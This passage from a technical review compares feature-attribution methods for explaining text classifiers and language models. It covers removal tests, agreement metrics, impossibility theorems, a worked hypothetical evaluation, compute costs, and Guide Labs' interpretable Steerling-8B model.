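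Basu and Chakraborty also tested sentiment in six other languages. The gradient's win rates with deletion again varied widely: 73% for LFM2 on French, 80% for Qwen on German, and 40% for Mistral on Arabic. Splitting words into many tokens doesn't seem to be the main cause. GPT-2 needs about eight times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, yet its gradient had a win rate of about 66% on Hindi.

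However, the results are too unstable to rank languages. The texts came from different datasets, so Basu and Chakraborty also translated the same SST-2 sentences into French and German. With the original datasets, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 15.8% on French and 52.4% on German. With the translations, the order reversed, with 37.6% on French and 34.1% on German. The paper also reports some inconsistent figures for the same setting. For the top 20% of tokens, the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 on French is 14.8% in one table and 49.6% in another.

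### Agreement between importance measures

Some researchers have judged a measure by how well its scores correlate with those of an established one. Neely, Schouten and colleagues examined this practice in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), using five measures and attention on a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

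The measures agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the LSTM. On DistilBERT, methods with a shared design agreed most. On IMDB, integrated gradients had a tau of .55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, but only .14 with DeepLIFT and .11 with LIME. Two measures may therefore agree closely because their formulas are alike, even if neither matches the model.

On BERT's planted shortcuts, gradient-times-input and zero-baseline integrated gradients gave matching results, but both often missed the decisive token. A developer who used one to check the other would have gained false confidence.

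Disagreement between importance measures is also poor evidence about whether they are faithful. In the two-word linear classifier, the gradient norm and gradient-times-input rank the words in opposite orders because the first correctly measures sensitivity and the second correctly measures contribution. They can agree only to the extent that those two quantities match. Lower agreement on DistilBERT could therefore mean that its output is further from a simple sum of word effects, even if some of the measures are faithful. The same problem weakens Mohankumar and colleagues' argument that attention became more faithful when its correlation with gradients rose.

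Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether explanations match their intuition for the use at hand. That tests plausibility, which Basu and Chakraborty found can be unrelated to faithfulness. On e-SNLI, the overlap between the top-scored tokens and the words people had marked was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04) for all three models they examined.

Removal tests also partly test agreement, because they compare a measure with the effects of removing words. This favors measures that work by removing words. In Madsen and colleagues' 2024 results for the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2, signed single-token removal scored 171% and a beam search for the most damaging order of removal scored 187%, compared with 106% for signed integrated gradients. Tests with planted shortcuts avoid this problem because testers know which tokens matter without using another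 measure. But a model may process texts containing an invented token differently from ordinary texts, so a measure that finds the shortcuts may not do as well on the rest of the data.

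## Choosing an explanation method for a given model and task

A developer with a model to debug has to pick a method even though these tests disagree. Two sets of theorems limit how far the developer can rely on one method everywhere, but they don't rule out a good choice for a particular model and question.

### No free lunch

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network's behaviour over a set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ mainly in which neighbourhood they use. The plain gradient uses tiny changes in any direction, integrated gradients uses copies of the whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1, and removal uses inputs with single features missing. The gradient norm doesn't fit this scheme because it gives only the gradient's length, and predicting how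 the output changes also requires its direction.

Let $f$ be the network, $G$ the set of simple models that an explanation may use, and $\ell$ the error of a simple model $g$ at an input $x$. The distance between the network and the simple models is the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x)$$

The theorem is that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. By the definition of $d$, every simple model has an error of at least $d$ at some input, so its largest error is at least $d$ on any neighbourhood that contains this input. The proof needs no assumptions about the network's architecture.

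In the two-word example where either word suffices, scores of 0 and 0 correctly predict the effect of removing either word alone but are wrong by 1 for removing both. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly predict the effect of removing both but are wrong by 0.5 for removing either one alone. If the explanation has to match the output for the full text, the best compromise gives each word 1/3 and is wrong by 1/3 in all three cases.

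The theorem does not rule out a best method for one neighbourhood. A developer who cares only about deleting single words can ignore the error on joint deletions. The theorem also rules nothing out when the network is linear, because $d$ is then zero. It doesn't show how large $d$ is for a trained text classifier.

Han and colleagues also found that the choice of neighbourhood can determine which method does best on a test. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, removal, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

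"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" (Han et al., 2022) recommends choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were simple enough. This favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous inputs, and LIME and removal for features that are either present or absent. The paper concludes that none of the eight methods it examines suits discrete inputs with many possible values, because a method that only switches features on and off can miss what happens at other values. Text has such inputs, since each position can hold any token in the vocabulary. This limitation matters less to a developer who wants to know what happens when a word is removed, because that question only requires treating the word as present or absent. It matters more to someone who wants to know what would happen if "good" became "dull".

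### When the scores add up but don't help

The second result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), concerns methods that many people consider more reliable than a plain gradient. These methods are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

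Suppose someone wants to use such a score to tell whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. Take a single feature with the value 1, a baseline of 0, and two possible models:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{11}{9}\,x & \text{if } x \le 0.9 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. The plain gradient at the input reflects this difference, since it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

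The general proof uses the same construction. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. They also assume that the model class can combine any behaviour near the input with straight segments elsewhere, which holds for neural networks of moderate size. They can then choose the behaviour near the input and the score independently by bending the function between that region and the baseline, so any two local behaviours can have the same score.

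Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. For any rule based only on the score, the two add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin toss also achieves. For small enough changes to a feature, however, the plain gradient can always show whether they affect the output.

A worst case need not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

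None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the most common question about text, which is how removing a word changes the output. Removing a word moves its embedding all the way to the baseline, so the baseline is within the range of changes, unlike in the theorem. But scores are still ambiguous when a text has several words, because the same score can go with different removal effects, as in the two-word examples.

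Knowing more about the model can also make a score informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how much someone can learn from an explanation if they know only what kind of function the model computes. Common explanations are uninformative under weak or no assumptions about that function, but become informative if it is known to be simple or robust. Testing a text classifier is the most practical way to learn whether its function has these properties.

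### Fixing the question and testing the candidates

The theorems suggest first deciding what the explanation should predict, then picking a few methods, and then checking how well each one predicts it on the given model and task.

For models that generate text, Nguyen lists five things to specify: the score to explain (such as a logit), what stays fixed, which output the score belongs to, how the model generates that output, and which features can receive credit. Each choice can change what a developer does next. For example, when a summary contains a false statement, the scores may point to a problem with how the model generates text or to a misleading passage in the source, depending on which features can receive credit.

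The test has to match those choices. It should alter only the features that can receive credit and record the same score that the method explained. If the explanation covers a whole answer, the tester should alter the prompt and recompute the probability of the original answer, because letting the model write a new one would test something else.

Earlier results suggest shortlisting the gradient norm for a BERT classifier, gradient-times-input for an LSTM, and gradients with corrected propagation rules for a decoder-only model. Each candidate needs exact settings, including the output being explained, the norm and any baseline.

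Completeness is a poor criterion for choosing between explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to be complete pass a completeness test trivially. The test is still useful for finding numerical errors. Nguyen found that integrated gradients left a large gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output in OLMoE, a language model that sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The subnetworks used changed along the integration path, and keeping them fixed made the gap much smaller. Nguyen also found that completeness and removal tests can disagree, so closing the gap doesn't guarantee a more faithful ranking.

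A comparison with random scores is essential. Basu and Chakraborty evaluated steps of reasoning written by ten large models using both comprehensiveness, a common raw score, and the win rate against random choices. The pass marks were 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate. The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score passed and the win rate didn't. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, the raw score was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%. The high raw score meant little because removing almost anything damaged the output.

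They also recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement. In their film-review example, the win rate fell from 92% with deletion to 68% with replacement, so reporting only the deletion result would overstate the evidence. They calculate a 95% interval for their results by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test texts, allowing repeats, and recomputing the result each time.

### A hypothetical example

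Suppose a developer suspects that an LSTM classifier relies on a single giveaway word. The developer trains a copy on data with a planted one-token shortcut, confirms that the copy has learned it, and uses two explanation methods to score the tokens in 200 test texts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Integrated gradients ranks the planted token first | Integrated gradients does not |
|---|---|---|
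| **Gradient norm ranks it first** | 160 texts | 24 texts |
| **Gradient norm does not** | 8 texts | 8 texts |

The gradient norm succeeds in 184 texts, a precision of 0.92, and integrated gradients in 168, a precision of 0.84. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

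The interval is 0.87 to 0.95 for the gradient norm and 0.78 to 0.88 for integrated gradients. The intervals overlap slightly, which might suggest that the difference could be chance. But both methods scored the same texts, so the developer should look at the 32 texts where only one of them succeeded. The difference in precision is $(24 - 8)/200 = 0.08$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(24 + 8) - (24 - 8)^2/200}}{200} = 0.028$$

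This gives an interval of about 0.03 to 0.13 for the difference, which excludes zero. If the developer had decided in advance to accept only methods with intervals entirely above 0.85, the gradient norm would qualify but integrated gradients would not. The gradient norm also takes much less compute, so it is the easy choice for one-token shortcuts.

The developer repeats the test with a shortcut made of two tokens in a certain order. The gradient norm puts both tokens in its top two in 20 texts, one of them in 176 and neither in 4. Its precision is $(2 \times 20 + 176)/400 = 0.54$, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.56. Integrated gradients puts both there in 140 texts, one in 50 and neither in 10, for a precision of 0.83 and an interval of 0.79 to 0.86. The gradient norm, which did better on the first test, is clearly worse on this one.

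A drop of this size is realistic, since the gradient norm's precision fell by about as much for the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues tested on short film reviews. The hypothetical developer could still screen texts with the gradient norm, which finds at least one of the two tokens in 98% of them, and then run integrated gradients on the texts that look suspicious. A report on the first test alone should state that the result covers only one-token shortcuts.

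The intervals for the two results reflect only the choice of test texts. A second training run could produce a network that combines the tokens differently, so the developer should repeat the test with several random seeds. The distance between tokens could also matter, because Bastings and colleagues kept the tokens of their two-token shortcuts at most 50 tokens apart. If the heat maps for the original classifier show no giveaway word, that is evidence only against the kinds of shortcut that the method has been able to find.

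### What each method costs

The table gives each method's computation in forward passes. It counts a backward pass as one forward pass, which is roughly right if the software skips the gradients for the weights. The text lengths are roughly those of the short film reviews, long film reviews and medical records in Madsen and colleagues' tests. A pass takes longer on a longer text, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

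| Method | 20 tokens | 180 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient-times-input | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Removing each token | 21 | 181 | 2,001 |
| Removing each token and each pair | 211 | 16,291 | 2,001,001 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

For texts of up to about 100 tokens, removing each token in turn takes no more compute than integrated gradients with 50 steps. Removal also shows exactly what would happen without a certain word, if that is what the user wants to know, and a gradient could at best give the same answer. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly argue that once a user has defined the task precisely, running the model many times can work better than a complex method.

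Direct removal requires many model runs when features can change by any amount. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to determine, with more than 90% sensitivity, whether a model with ten continuous features responds to a small change in them, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Deleting single words is much easier because there are few possible changes. Deleting pairs of words is practical for a sentence but not for a medical record.

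For long documents, a developer can reduce the number of model passes by removing whole sentences one at a time, then testing individual tokens only in the most important sentence. With 100 sentences of 20 tokens each, this takes 101 passes for the sentences and 20 more for the tokens, instead of 2,001 to test every token. This approach can fail when two sentences contain the same evidence. The results of any removal method are also only as reliable as the model's response to text with parts missing.

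Gradients make the most sense when a developer needs many explanations. For a million reviews of 180 tokens each, removing each token in turn takes 181 million forward passes, while a plain gradient takes the equivalent of two million. The developer can compare the token rankings from the two methods on a few hundred reviews and, if they agree well enough, use the gradient for the rest.

### Testing, repairing or retraining

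Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing every case, which is the most cautious response to the variation. The obvious objection is that the testing never ends, because a new task, a new prompt or further training can make an earlier test irrelevant.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that even a perfectly faithful method can rank features differently after a model is retrained. When features are strongly correlated, two equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves some pairs of features unranked. The proof assumes only that such models exist, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. In text, words that often appear together could cause this problem. A developer debugging one particular model needs faithfulness more than stability, but shouldn't present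 that model's heat map as a fact about the task.

Another approach is to correct the rules for passing gradients through the network, as Ali and colleagues did for attention and layer normalisation. This takes little compute and has produced large improvements. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) extends this work with a method that scores both input tokens and internal components. The paper tests the token scores by setting either the top-scored tokens or all the others to zero and recording the probability of the original prediction.

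Repairs to gradient-based measures have so far been specific to an architecture. Mamba needed different rules from BERT, and for Qwen 2.5 the best combination of rules changed with model size. A repair also has to target a particular way of removing input, so a repaired gradient is a better candidate but still needs testing.

Another option is to train the model so that faithfulness tests on it are meaningful, as Madsen and colleagues did when they trained RoBERTa to handle masked text. Basu and Chakraborty object to a related method, which fine-tunes a model on altered inputs only for evaluation. They argue that this shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle such inputs, while an audit has to examine the model that people actually use. The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model. But this kind of training only makes an unfaithful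 measure easier to detect, and gradient-times-input still did poorly on models trained this way.

### Building the explanation into the model

The most ambitious response is to design a model whose explanations are part of its computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

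Guide Labs defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes, such as masking a token. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the scores predict how the output will respond to those changes, within a stated tolerance. If $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the logit, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ the change that the scores predict and $\xi$ the tolerance, then

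$$\lvert \Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell} \rvert \le \xi$$

The second condition is validity, which means that training has prepared the model for the changed inputs. This is easier to check than whether an explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and it requires the developer to name the changes in advance. Inherent interpretability adds three more conditions. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate and make sense to people, and the variables together must account for enough of the prediction.

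Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Just before its final layer, it splits the vector $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which Guide Labs built by automatically labelling its training texts. Because the final layer is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts, and computing a concept's contribution requires no gradient.

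Guide Labs compared language models with and without this module at several sizes, across three orders of magnitude of training compute. The module slightly shifted how the loss improves with scale, but there was no sign that it hurt larger models more. Measures of how well the concepts worked improved with scale. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B. The other models in this comparison used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance.

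The three parts always add up to $h$ because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are useful. A better measure is how much of the prediction the concepts explain. After the second stage of training, the known and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 88% of the logit, measured by the absolute size of the contributions. This figure includes the concepts without labels, so it isn't the share that a person could understand. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder, which would raise the figure to 100%, but kept it because the model's performance suffered too much.

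Guide Labs found a separate problem when it tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its earlier layers. After the first stage of training, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly their directions were added. Training had not included such changes, so the intervention failed the validity condition. Additional training on steering improved the results. Later instruction training made the known and unlabelled concepts overlap more, and the measure of dependence between them rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

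Steerling-8B still relies on integrated gradients to identify which input words mattered, because its concept scores explain only the last step, from $h$ to the output, and an ordinary transformer computes $h$ from the text. The baseline uses mask tokens, which the model saw in training, so masking a word satisfies the validity condition. The input scores may still fail to predict the effect of masking a word. None of the four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracks tests this, since all four concern concepts.

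Guide Labs defines the importance of an input token as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it. Steerling-8B can handle this replacement, which makes masking a more trustworthy test of integrated gradients, though the test is still necessary. A developer could measure the change directly for short prompts and use the results to test integrated gradients on longer ones.

A developer who already has a finished model, such as a BERT classifier, can't use a method that requires training the model to be interpretable, and has to choose among the other options. A team about to train a new model can weigh the benefits of such a method against the labeling and compute it requires. Guide Labs had to label its training data with concepts and used about 161,000 GPU-hours for the first stage of training alone.
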